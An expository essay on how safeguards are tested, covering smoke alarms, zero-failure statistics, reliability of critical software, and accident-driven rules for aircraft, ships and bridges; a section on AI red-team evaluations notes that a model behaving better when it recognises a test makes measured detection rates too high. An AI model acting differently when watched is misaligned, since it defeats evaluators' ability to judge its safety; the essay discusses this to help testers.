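# Testing a Safeguard Against the Threat It Is Designed to Stop

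## What counts as testing a safeguard against its threat

A safeguard is a device, procedure or group of people meant to stop a particular threat or limit its harm. The threat can be an accident, such as a fire or a bird flying into a jet engine, or a person acting deliberately, such as a smuggler or a hacker. In *You Have a "Safeguard(s)" in Place*, Nair (2023) counts operating procedures and trained staff as safeguards in oil and chemical plants, along with engineered controls, and notes that safeguards are also called "barriers" or "independent protection layers".

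Most safeguards are idle most of the time, which makes it hard to tell a good one from a broken one. Testers can stage the threat and watch what happens, or they can wait for real incidents and study those. People in aviation, shipping, airport security, software and AI do both. The household smoke alarm is a convenient first example because nearly every home has one and researchers have tested it in many different ways.

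### Four checks on a smoke alarm

A householder can see that a smoke alarm is on the ceiling, press its button to check that it makes a noise, or spray canned smoke to check that smoke sets it off. The most demanding check is to start a smouldering fire in an armchair and see whether the alarm sounds early enough for someone asleep down the hall to get out. Each check covers something substantial that the one before it misses.

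Almost all American homes have a smoke alarm, but having one installed doesn't mean it works. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) found that 99% of homes had a smoke alarm. But when field teams tested 1,314 smoke and carbon monoxide alarms in 985 homes, only 79% worked as found. Another 13% worked once the team had dealt with a dead or missing battery, and 9% did not work at all. About 16% of households had no working alarm of either type, though nearly all of them had an alarm installed. Asking householders is also unreliable, since 16% of those who believed that all their alarms worked had at least one that didn't.

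Pressing the test button would have caught many of these. According to First Alert Store's *Product Support & Resources*, a page from an alarm manufacturer, the button usually checks the electronics, the power connection and the sounder. Pressing it is free, but a third of households with smoke alarms never do it. The button doesn't test whether smoke can reach the sensor, so an alarm with dust-clogged vents can still sound when someone presses it. For this reason, the US fire alarm code, as quoted in QRFS's *Testing Smoke Detectors with Smoke in a Can*, requires whoever tests a smoke detector to make sure that smoke enters the sensing chamber.

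Canned smoke reaches an alarm as a dense puff from a short distance away. Smoke from a real fire drifts through rooms and thins out on the way, and different fires produce different kinds of smoke. Household alarms mostly use one of two sensors. An ionization alarm runs a tiny current through the air and sounds when smoke particles disturb it. A photoelectric alarm shines a light and sounds when smoke scatters it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared the two by burning furniture in real houses. NIST (2008) reported that ionization alarms reacted earlier to flaming fires and photoelectric alarms earlier to smouldering ones. The firefighters' union IAFF quotes NIST as saying that photoelectric alarms sensed smouldering fires 30 minutes earlier on average, and that ionization alarms sometimes failed to sound even in a room thick with smoke. Despite these differences,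 an alarm of either type can pass a test with canned smoke.

A smoke alarm also has to wake people who are asleep. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) collects the research on this. A closed lightweight door reduces the alarm's sound by 10 to 20 decibels, and young children, people short of sleep and people who have been drinking are less likely to wake.

### How a challenge test works

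A demand is an occasion when the threat arrives and the safeguard has to work. In a challenge test, the tester creates a demand on purpose by presenting the safeguard with a staged version of its threat, called the stand-in threat, and records whether the safeguard stops it. Looking at the ceiling and pressing the button are useful inspections but not challenge tests. Using the spray can or the burning armchair is a challenge test, though the two stand-ins differ greatly in quality.

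The tester begins by choosing the threat. NIST chose its fires using statistics on both deaths and frequency. Flaming and smouldering fires in upholstered furniture and mattresses filled the top four places by number of deaths, while cooking materials caught fire more than five times as often as anything else. A tester who ranked fires only by frequency would have tested mostly cooking fires.

The next step is to build a stand-in for the threat, as the history of the US smoke alarm standard illustrates. UL, the safety organisation whose standard US alarms follow, found that polyurethane foam, the stuffing in modern sofas, gives off smoke unlike the test smokes then in use. A task group developed two new tests, one with flaming foam and one with smouldering foam. The revised standard also added a cooking test, in which the alarm must tolerate smoke from broiling hamburgers. In *A Study on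 the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms*, Cleary (2016) tested six units of each of 45 models then on the market. In the old test smoke, from a cotton wick, their sensitivities covered nearly the whole range that the standard allowed. Cleary concluded that no model was likely to meet every requirement of the new tests. CPSC (2017), summarising the results, counted three quarters of the models as meeting at most one of the three criteria. Whether the alarms looked adequate depended heavily on what the laboratory burned and where it set the pass mark.

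How smoke reaches the alarm matters as much as the smoke itself. Cleary measured sensitivity in a small smoke box but ran the foam tests in a full-sized room. Whole houses add doors and distance. Ahrens describes trials in which closed doors let so little smoke escape that alarms in hallways and adjacent rooms detected none of it. With the same fire, the same alarm would pass in the bedroom but fail in the hall. Some threats are also hard to create the same way twice. NIST found smouldering fires so difficult to reproduce that it warned against comparing their timings with those from similar tests in the 1970s.

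The tester also has to decide, before the test, what will count as stopping the threat. A smoke alarm never puts out a fire. It buys time, so the sensible criterion compares the time available with the time required:

- The available time runs from the alarm until conditions in the house become unsurvivable.
- The required time is what people need to wake up, get moving and walk out.

The alarm has worked if the time available for escape is longer than the time needed. NIST has used this comparison to estimate the chance of escape when an alarm sounds at a given smoke concentration, as a basis for setting pass levels in the foam tests.

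Whether an alarm appears to work depends a lot on how testers define "unsurvivable." Flaming fires took an average of 17 minutes to make a house unsurvivable in the 1970s tests, but only 3 minutes in the later NIST tests. An alarm that sounds two minutes after ignition would leave 15 minutes to escape in the first case and one minute in the second. Most people would call the first a success and the second a near-failure, though the alarm behaved identically. NIST attributes part of the drop to its criteria for "unsurvivable" and the rest to faster-growing fires. If the testers had chosen the criteria after seeing the results, they could have reached almost any conclusion they wanted.

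The last step, recording the result, also needs care. The CPSC field teams recorded the state of each alarm as they found it and, separately, its state after a battery fix. If they had kept only the second result, they would have reported that about 90% of alarms work, instead of 79%. Both figures are accurate, but the higher one describes alarms just after a technician's visit, so only the lower one is much use for judging whether alarms would work in a fire today.

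### How safeguards disappoint

The most obvious way a safeguard can fail is by not acting. Ahrens analysed fire department reports from 2012 to 2016 and found that alarms operated in 88% of the home fires where they were present and the fire was large enough to trigger them. In about 25,700 fires a year, they should have sounded but didn't, and the most common reason was a missing or disconnected battery.

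A safeguard can also act and still let the threat through, and a test that records only whether it acted would count that as a success. In the same data, 42% of home fire deaths happened in fires where a smoke alarm operated. Alarms still help. There were 5.7 deaths per thousand reported fires with a working alarm and 12.3 without one. But the people who died despite a working alarm were more likely to have been close to where the fire started, to have fought it themselves, to have a disability or to be at least 75. For some of them, no alarm would have been early enough. Ahrens also cites English figures in which the alarm operated but did not raise the alarm in 11 to 12% of home fires. In about 60% of those, somebody had already noticed the fire, so the failure didn't matter. In 13%, the occupants failed to respond.

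Finally, a safeguard can do its job and still cause a new harm. Lee's *Smoke Alarm Paradox* reports 17 cases between 1999 and 2011 in which a smoke alarm started the fire, usually because an electrical component had failed. In most of them, the alarm detected its own smoke and alerted the people at home. Seventeen cases in twelve years is very few, and nobody was hurt in the four that Lee describes in detail.

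False alarms, in which the safeguard acts with no threat present, are a much bigger problem. In the CPSC survey, 42% of households with smoke alarms had a false alarm in the past year, mostly from cooking, while 3% had a fire. People get fed up and take the battery out, so an alarm that goes off too easily may not work when there is a fire. Among householders who thought some of their smoke alarms did not work, 27% said they had disabled them on purpose.

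Testing only for missed fires can mislead, since anyone can build an alarm that never misses a fire by making it sensitive enough. Three photoelectric models in Cleary's study passed both foam tests but failed the hamburger test, and testing for misses alone would have ranked them best. Laboratories had been staging fires for about thirty years before NIST offered data, in 2008, for setting criteria for what a smoke alarm should ignore, "amazingly for the first time", as its summary put it. The cooking test still has limits. Toast gives off particles that trigger ionization alarms but produces almost no visible smoke, so photoelectric alarms mostly stay quiet. Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) compared alarms built to the new standard with older designs across a range of cooking and found that the new ones were not clearly better at staying silent. They still think the hamburger test is worth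 having as a minimum requirement, because it keeps manufacturers from making alarms oversensitive to pass the foam tests.

### Accidents and attackers

Fires change over the years, but not in response to smoke alarms. Faster-growing fires account for part of the drop from 17 minutes to 3. Standards bodies can catch up with such changes by updating their test fires from time to time. They can also use past frequencies as a guide to future ones, as NIST did when it picked its test fires.

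A person who wants to defeat a safeguard is another matter. Suppose that a safeguard stops 95% of threats that arrive by method A and 40% of those that arrive by method B. If the threats are accidents, and nine in ten happen to take method A, the safeguard stops

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895,

or about 90% of what arrives. An attacker who has worked this out will use method B every time, and the figure falls to 40%. For accidents, the number that matters is an average over methods, weighted by how often each turns up. For a well-informed attacker it is the minimum over all the methods that the attacker knows about and can afford. Real attackers fall somewhere in between, because they have limited money and incomplete information, and some of them are not very good at it.

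A test against attackers also becomes outdated in a way that a fire test does not. Publishing the exact recipe for the smouldering foam test has no effect on future sofa fires, but publishing the list of weapons that an airport checkpoint has practised on helps attackers choose something else. Organisations that face attackers therefore often work down a fixed list and also hire a red team, a group with permission to play the attacker and look for its own way through.

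### What people can learn without staging anything

Safeguards can also be studied on paper, without testing. Nobody can put sleeping families into burning houses, so NIST measured alarm times in staged fires and modelled the escape, including a delay before people start to move and a slower walking pace through smoke. Lee gives a smaller example, following earlier work on how often to test. For an alarm with a failure rate of four per million hours, in service for ten years and replaced within two weeks of being found dead, Lee calculates 33.5 weeks out of action with yearly tests and 5 weeks with monthly ones. At that failure rate only about three alarms in ten would break within the decade, so the 33.5 weeks is presumably the average for those that do; the average over all alarms would be nearer ten. The calculation required no fires and no ten-year wait, but it depends on a failure rate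 that somebody had to get from the field and, as Lee points out, on a simplified picture of how alarms age.

The other alternative is the record of real incidents. It includes conditions that a laboratory struggles to imitate, such as real furniture, closed doors and missing batteries, but it is hard to interpret. In the CPSC survey, 39 households had had an accidental fire in the past year. The smoke alarm alerted 21 of them, and the other 18 did not hear it go off. The failure rate depends on how many of those 18 alarms were exposed to enough smoke to set them off. If all of them were, the rate is 46%. But only 5 of the 18 households thought that enough smoke had reached the alarm. If it never did in the other 13 homes, those fires did not test the alarm, and the rate is 5 failures in 26 fires, or 19%. Both rates rest on a small sample and on people's memories. Fire department reports cover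 far more fires, but an earlier CPSC survey that Ahrens cites found that households dealt with 97% of home fires without calling the fire department. The reports therefore leave out most of the fires that people caught early, some of them presumably thanks to an alarm.

A staged fire, a calculation and incident reports can thus lead to three different conclusions about the same alarm, all of them correct. For any safeguard, whether in a jet engine or an AI system, the question is what each kind of evidence can show that the others cannot.

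## How much a clean test or a quiet record proves

Suppose that a company has the same safeguard at 100 sites and that none of them has had an incident for ten years. The managers will probably conclude that the safeguard works. But the number of incidents they should expect is a product of two numbers:

expected incidents = number of demands × failure probability per demand.

If the threat reaches each of the company's 100 sites once every ten years, the company faces 100 demands in a decade, and a safeguard that fails 1% of the time lets one through on average. If the threat reaches each site once in a thousand years, the company faces an average of one demand in a decade, and a safeguard that never works also lets one through on average. In both cases, the chance of a decade with no incidents is about 37%, so the managers can't tell from the incident log alone which safeguard they have.

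Few homes have a fire in any given year, so most families with a dead smoke alarm will get through the year without finding out that it doesn't work. A quiet record can mislead professionals too. *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?* (2011), a conference talk for safety analysts in the chemical industry, describes review meetings where somebody puts the frequency of an accident at zero because it has never happened. Judging the safeguard separately from the threat requires counting the demands, which are the occasions when the safeguard is needed. That is easy in a challenge test, because the tester creates them.

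### Counting clean demands

If a safeguard fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To find out how bad a safeguard could be and still plausibly produce a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any safeguard worse than this would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. Statisticians call the result an upper 95% confidence limit. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had performed an operation more than 30 times without seeing a disastrous complication.

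| Clean demands | Rule of three | Exact 95% limit | Exact 99% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

Showing at 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 demands without a failure. A safeguard that fails 0.5% of the time, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of passing this test. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 0.035%. A single failure doesn't prove that the safeguard misses the target, but it raises the total number of demands needed to about 473. If the engineers change the safeguard in response to the failure, they have a new safeguard and should restart the count from zero.

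The space shuttle had 24 successful flights before Challenger was lost in January 1986. In an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Richard Feynman objected that officials had treated those flights as evidence of safety, even though the joints in the booster rockets had been eroding in ways nobody understood. He compared this to Russian roulette, where the fact "that the first shot got off safely is little comfort for the ...". By the formula, 24 clean flights leave an upper limit of 11.7%, slightly more than 1 in 9, on the risk of losing a shuttle on a flight. Managers at the time put that risk at 1 in 100,000, and engineers put it at about 1 in 100. A later NASA analysis, reported by collectSPACE, estimated it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which included Challenger's last. If those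 estimates are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so the clean record was mostly luck.

A confidence limit is the worst case that is still plausible, so it is a poor best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that using such limits in further calculations can make the results far too pessimistic. Suppose a plant needs both of its safeguards to work and has tested each 300 times without a failure. Adding the two 1% limits gives 2%. But if the combined failure rate were 2%, the chance of both runs coming out clean would be about 0.25%, far below the 5% used to set each limit. The proper limit for the pair is about 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* instead recommends that analysts state what they believed before the test, including everything they know about similar cases, and then update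 those beliefs with the results. It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice for people with relevant knowledge, but it also makes it easier for optimists to understate the risk.

### Thirty years or a few weeks

The company with 100 sites and one demand per site every ten years collects 10 demands a year, so it would need about 30 years to reach 299. A test rig that stages ten demands a day would reach the same count in a month.

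Few companies leave a safeguard unchanged for 30 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) notes that any change to software restarts the count, unless somebody can justify carrying over the old results. A company that updates its safeguard every three years will never record more than 30 demands on any one version, which is only enough to show a failure rate below about 10%.

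The UK nuclear industry has used the faster method. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) describe in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* how the computerised system that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency went through 5,000 simulated demands. The tests were meant to show, at the 99% confidence that the UK nuclear regulator recommends, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. That requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. The calculation depends on several conditions, which Bishop and Povyakalo take from an international safety standard. The mix of simulated accidents has to match what the reactor would face, the runs have to be independent, and the testers need a reliable way to notice a failure. Failures are fairly easy to notice in a reactor test because every simulated accident should end in a shutdown.

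Daniels and Tudor think people misuse such statistics when they apply them to software. A program that mishandles 29 February and is started on 1 March 2016 will run for 35,040 hours without a fault, then fail on 29 February 2020. A program with a counter that overflows will work 65,535 times in a row and then fail. In both examples the probability of failure changes between trials, so (1 − p)^n is the wrong formula. Daniels and Tudor also doubt that a million copies running for an hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours.

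Part of this objection can be answered for the reactor system. Operators normally reset the system after each shutdown, so the software is in the same state at every demand and a counter cannot build up. Testers can also fit years of demands into a short period if the system responds the same way however long it has been waiting. A smoke alarm doesn't meet that condition because its battery runs down while it waits, and safeguards that deteriorate when idle need a separate calculation based on how often somebody checks them. The leap-year example is harder to answer, because a test rig that never simulates 29 February will not find the fault, no matter how many demands it stages.

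### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be much better than 99% reliable. Aviation authorities ask that critical equipment on airliners fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

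By the rule of three, showing that a system's failure rate is below one per billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. The world's jet airliners fly about 50 million hours a year, according to *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013), so all of them would have to carry the same software for 60 years without a failure. Laboratory testing is no more practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the expected wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

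Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. If the observer starts out knowing essentially nothing about the failure rate, the probability that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should therefore give even odds on another 1,000, and would need to see a billion such hours before giving even odds on another billion.

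An observer who already trusts the system can reach the conclusion sooner, but only by having believed it in advance. In one of their examples, somebody wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. That person must have put the chance at about 46% before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider other reasons engineers have to trust a system, such as a good development method. If a method has succeeded on all of n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Finding and fixing faults also helps, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. In one set of test data from a command and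 control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average running time between failures less than fourfold. Combining all this evidence justifies more confidence than any one part of it, but in their judgement not nearly enough for the most demanding requirements. Even if engineers did build a system that met those requirements, nobody would know that it did until it had been through "a very great deal of operational use".

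In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier message and found it still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but confidence in those tests now depended on whether the test equipment was trustworthy and would recognise a wrong answer. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. A proposed British reactor design needed a protection system that failed at most once in a billion demands, 100 times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B's protection system twenty years earlier. They also explained that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system, the budget and the evidence available, correcting readers who had credited them with a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000.

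Most safeguards are easier to test than a flight control computer because they act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives an input once a month, and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They add that slow systems usually take longer to run each input, and that somebody has to check every answer. Even so, rare inputs make it feasible to test an emergency shutdown system by staging demands, which is hopeless for software that steers an aircraft continuously.

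Aircraft software is nonetheless far more reliable than anyone could have shown beforehand, and people learned this only by flying it. Bishop calculates that if it were only as reliable as tests can show, with one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours in each of 100 critical systems, there would be about 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year worldwide. The actual number was around 40, from all causes.

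Bishop proposes a partial solution that relies on engineers fixing faults as they appear. Suppose the software has one dangerous fault, each failure gives engineers a 10% chance of finding and removing it, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. If airlines ground the fleet after each failure, the fault will cause ten failures on average before it is removed, and 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. If they keep flying during a three-month repair, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles. These numbers are Bishop's estimates, and he acknowledges that the earliest passengers may bear more of the risk.

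### What a clean result is worth

The rule of three deals with how often a safeguard fails in the test. Often the tester wants to decide between two possibilities, that the safeguard is good or that it is bad, using a test that can get either one wrong. For this, the useful quantity is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under each possibility. Let q1 be the chance that one trial exposes a bad safeguard, and q0 the chance that the same trial defeats a good one. After n independent clean trials, the ratio is

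[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

The new odds that the safeguard is bad are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. The calculation applies to any safeguard, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) developed it for AI models, where red teams try to get a model to produce something harmful.

If a red team's campaigns succeed against 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones, a failed campaign is one ninth as likely with a bad model as with a good one (0.1/0.9). Somebody who thought the model was equally likely to be good or bad should now put the chance of "bad" at 10%. Kaur expresses this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is bad, and the failed campaign provides 3.17 bits. A more aggressive team might succeed against 90% of bad models and 85% of good ones. Its failure gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, which lowers the chance of "bad" only from 50%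 to 40%. Five failed campaigns by this team provide 2.92 bits, less than one by the first team. Both teams could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate against bad models. The rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, but they explain why a formidable red team is not necessarily informative, since a single failure by a team that beats nearly every model is probably due to chance.

A fixed list of test inputs has the opposite weakness, because a clean run proves little when failures are rare. Suppose a bad model fails on 1 input in 1,000 and a good one on 1 in 2,000. A clean run of 520 inputs then lowers the chance that the model is bad from 50% to about 43%, and it would take about 4,400 clean inputs to match that one discriminating campaign. If both failure rates were ten times higher, the same 520 clean inputs would lower the chance to about 7%. For the same reason, the shuttle's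 24 clean flights hardly helped anyone choose between the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 failure rate and the managers' 1 in 100,000. A clean record had a 79% chance under the first estimate and nearly a 100% chance under the second.

The ratio needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Starting from even odds, this regulator needs the evidence to shift the odds by a factor of 100. If a bad model fails on 1% of inputs and a good one on half as many, that takes 915 clean trials, three times the 299 that satisfy the rule of three. If both rates are a tenth as high, it takes 9,204.

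### Checking the test itself

None of this works unless the tester knows q1. The direct way to learn it is with a positive control, a case known to contain the flaw. Someone testing smoke alarms could include a few with sealed vents. If those pass the test, other blocked alarms presumably would have too. For AI red teams, the control is a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch them.

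A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate of how often a test catches a bad safeguard. If it catches 9 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. At 55%, with q0 still at 10%, a clean result only halves the odds of a bad safeguard, while a tester who assumed 90% would think it had cut them ninefold. The planted flaw may also be easier to find than the real one. An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test is an extreme case, because the rate measured on a control that doesn't do this is too high for that model. Measuring q0 is harder still, since it requires a safeguard already known to be good.

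The exponent n in the formula is also correct only if the trials are independent. By Kaur's accounting, an expert who makes a hundred attempts on an AI model, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting afresh with a different expert, or at least with no memory of the first. Inputs that testers write as variations on a template aren't independent either. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar trials and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 299 clean trials count as about 88, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. The correction is approximate, but omitting it always makes the safeguard look more reliable than the trials show.

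Trials can also share a fault in the test equipment. If there is a 1% chance that the failure detector is unplugged, a bad safeguard has at least a 1% chance of a clean run, however long the run is. Even a million clean trials therefore can't raise the odds that the safeguard works by more than a factor of about 100. A positive control is an easy way to check that the detector is plugged in.

The same caution applies to adding a second or third safeguard. Suppose three programs vote on every decision, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. One explanation, from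 Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard, so when one program fails on an input, the others may be more likely to fail on it too. Testers also can't rule out rare joint failures by watching for them. Butler and Finelli give a case in which joint failures are 1,000 times more frequent than independence implies, but a century of testing would still probably show none.

### Threats that nobody tested

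A clean run is also evidence only about the kinds of threat in the test. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives the example of a system that has passed 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand. If real demands arrive in the same proportions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is 0.1%. But one class is so rare that it received only six of the tests. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the same test results give a limit of about 4%. Another 300 clean tests of the rare class would bring the limit down to 0.22%.

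Getting the mix of tests right can be the hardest part. A case study submitted to REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, describes how researchers applied this kind of testing to software in nuclear plants. They had trouble simulating realistic reactor accidents and choosing tests from them at random, but little trouble with the statistics.

The gap is widest when testers leave some kinds of threat out altogether. Suppose that the kinds they tested make up 80% of real threats, that the safeguard fails against those at most 1% of the time, and that nobody knows anything about how it does against the other 20%. Littlewood and Strigini describe the cautious way to treat an assumption that may not hold, which is to count every case where it breaks down as a failure. The most that anyone can then guarantee is a failure probability of

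0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.208,

or 20.8%. The safeguard may well do better, since one that stops most threats often stops their relatives too, but that is an argument about how the threats resemble each other, and the clean tests don't supply it. More tests of the same kinds hardly help. A million more could remove the 0.8, but the other 20% would remain.

Thirty clean tests of the neglected kinds, however, would lower the limit to about 2% by Bishop and Povyakalo's method. This assumes the neglected kinds stay at 20% of what arrives, as they might with accidents but not with a well-informed attacker.

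## What real incidents show, and what waiting for them costs

Real incidents can involve threats that nobody thought to test for, and many safeguards exist because an accident exposed a gap. But the accident has to happen first, and the lesson can take decades to reach everyone who needs it.

### From an accident to a new rule

In US transport, the process usually starts with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. It can't make rules. For aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does that, and it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and weigh costs against benefits before issuing a rule. Manufacturers and airlines then have to design, buy and install whatever the rule requires.

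The US developed many of its rules on escaping from a burning aircraft in response to accidents. In *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection*, the US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) listed five accidents that led the FAA to change its standards.

| Accident | Deaths | What happened | What the FAA then required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City, 1965 | 43 | A crash on landing ruptured a fuel line and started a fire | Simulated evacuations in 90 seconds; standards for exit sizes, slides and aisle lighting |
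| Los Angeles, 1978 | 2 | After an overrun, fire and heat destroyed slides before everyone was out | Stronger, more fire-resistant slides, with tests of both |
| Cincinnati, 1983 | 23 | A flash fire filled the cabin after an emergency landing | Less flammable seat cushions, escape path markings, lavatory smoke detectors, more extinguishers |
| Manchester, UK, 1985 | 55 | An engine failed and fuel caught fire; a faulty door and cramped exits delayed escape | Better exit design, access, lighting and markings |
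| Los Angeles, 1991 | 22 | A landing aircraft hit another on the runway; passengers died from smoke while waiting to get out | Better access to emergency exits |

The 22 deaths in 1991 are those on the larger aircraft. All 12 people on the commuter plane it hit also died.

The FAA can move quickly after an accident. It set up a task force the year after the Salt Lake City crash and introduced the evacuation requirement a year later. The seat cushion rule came out in 1984, the year after the Cincinnati fire, and gave airlines three years to refit their aircraft. Testing helped because FAA researchers had already been burning seats with fire-blocking layers in a full-sized cabin, so they had a solution ready when the accident created demand for one.

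The inspector general complained that the FAA did little between accidents. It gave top research priority to topics that had come up in accidents, and no accident since 1991 had led to an update. FAA officials explained that most people now survive accidents, thanks to safer seats and cabins that burn less easily. They may well be right, but a regulator that learns mainly from deaths will learn less as its safeguards improve, even if passengers and cabins are changing.

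### The Titanic

British rules before 1912 set the minimum number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, on a scale that stopped at 10,000 tons. The Titanic was over 46,000 tons. According to the British inquiry under Lord Mersey, it had 2,201 people on board and lifeboat places for 1,178, more than the law required. The sinking killed 1,490 of them.

A former official at the Board of Trade, which set the lifeboat rules, told the Titanic inquiry that he had seen no need for stricter rules while the Atlantic passenger trade had a clean safety record. But liners had rarely needed to put everyone into lifeboats, so the record was poor evidence that they carried enough.

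The disaster also exposed problems that no one would have found by counting lifeboats. Only 711 people survived, so hundreds of lifeboat places went unused. The crew of the Californian, a ship close enough to help, did not hear the distress calls because its only radio operator had gone to bed.

Governments signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea in London in January 1914, less than two years after the Titanic sank. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board, regular boat drills and a continuous radio watch on many passenger ships, and it set up an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. The First World War kept the convention from coming into force. Some countries adopted parts of it themselves, and a successor convention took effect in 1933, 21 years after the sinking.

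### The Baltimore bridge

On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge collapsed, and six road workers died.

A fender of crushable concrete and timber surrounded the pier, and four "dolphins", round structures standing in the water, were meant to slow or deflect a ship that had gone off course. According to NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), inspectors had rated this protection as in place and functioning properly. The Dali missed all four dolphins and hit the pier with more than four times the force it could withstand.

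In 1980 a container ship called the Blue Nagoya lost its steering and hit the same pier. The fender stopped it, with only minor damage to the pier's columns, and workers rebuilt the fender to the original design. But the Blue Nagoya weighed about a tenth as much as the Dali, so the collision showed only that the fender could stop a much smaller ship. The ships using the port kept getting bigger.

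Another accident in 1980 had already led to a better way of judging the risk. A cargo ship brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, killing 35 people, and the NTSB asked the federal highway agency to develop standards for protecting piers. The standards arrived in 1991, as a guide from AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. The guide estimates how often a ship will bring down a bridge:

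annual frequency of collapse = ships per year × chance that a ship goes off course × chance that it then hits the pier × chance that the hit causes a collapse × an adjustment for anything shielding the pier.

Engineers work this out for each type of ship and each exposed pier, then add up the results. For the most important bridges, the total should be no more than 0.0001, or one collapse in 10,000 years. After the accident, the NTSB calculated a total of 0.0029 for the Key Bridge, or about one collapse in 340 years. That is almost 30 times the limit, but a bridge with this risk would still have an 87% chance of lasting 47 years, the Key Bridge's age, without a collapse. The calculation could have revealed the problem without a real or staged collision, which the bridge's years without a collapse could not have done.

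The bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, never did the calculation. Federal rules require new bridges on the main highway network to meet the standard, but nobody can force the owners of older bridges to assess them. People in Baltimore had foreseen the danger. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) describes a 2006 harbour safety committee meeting at which the authority's representative said that the bridge was not designed to withstand a large ship. The committee discussed pier protection for years afterwards, with no result.

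The NTSB then looked for other bridges in the same position, which meant those built before 1996 with piers in the water, enough height for ocean-going ships and at least 100 such ships a year passing underneath. It found 72, and the owners of only four had recently assessed the risk. The NTSB urged the owners of the other 68 to do the calculation. NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses* reports that by November 2025, 45 years after the Florida collapse, owners had found 14 bridges over the limit and 22 under it, and had not finished the calculation for the remaining 32. The NTSB has not checked the owners' results.

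### A review board for software

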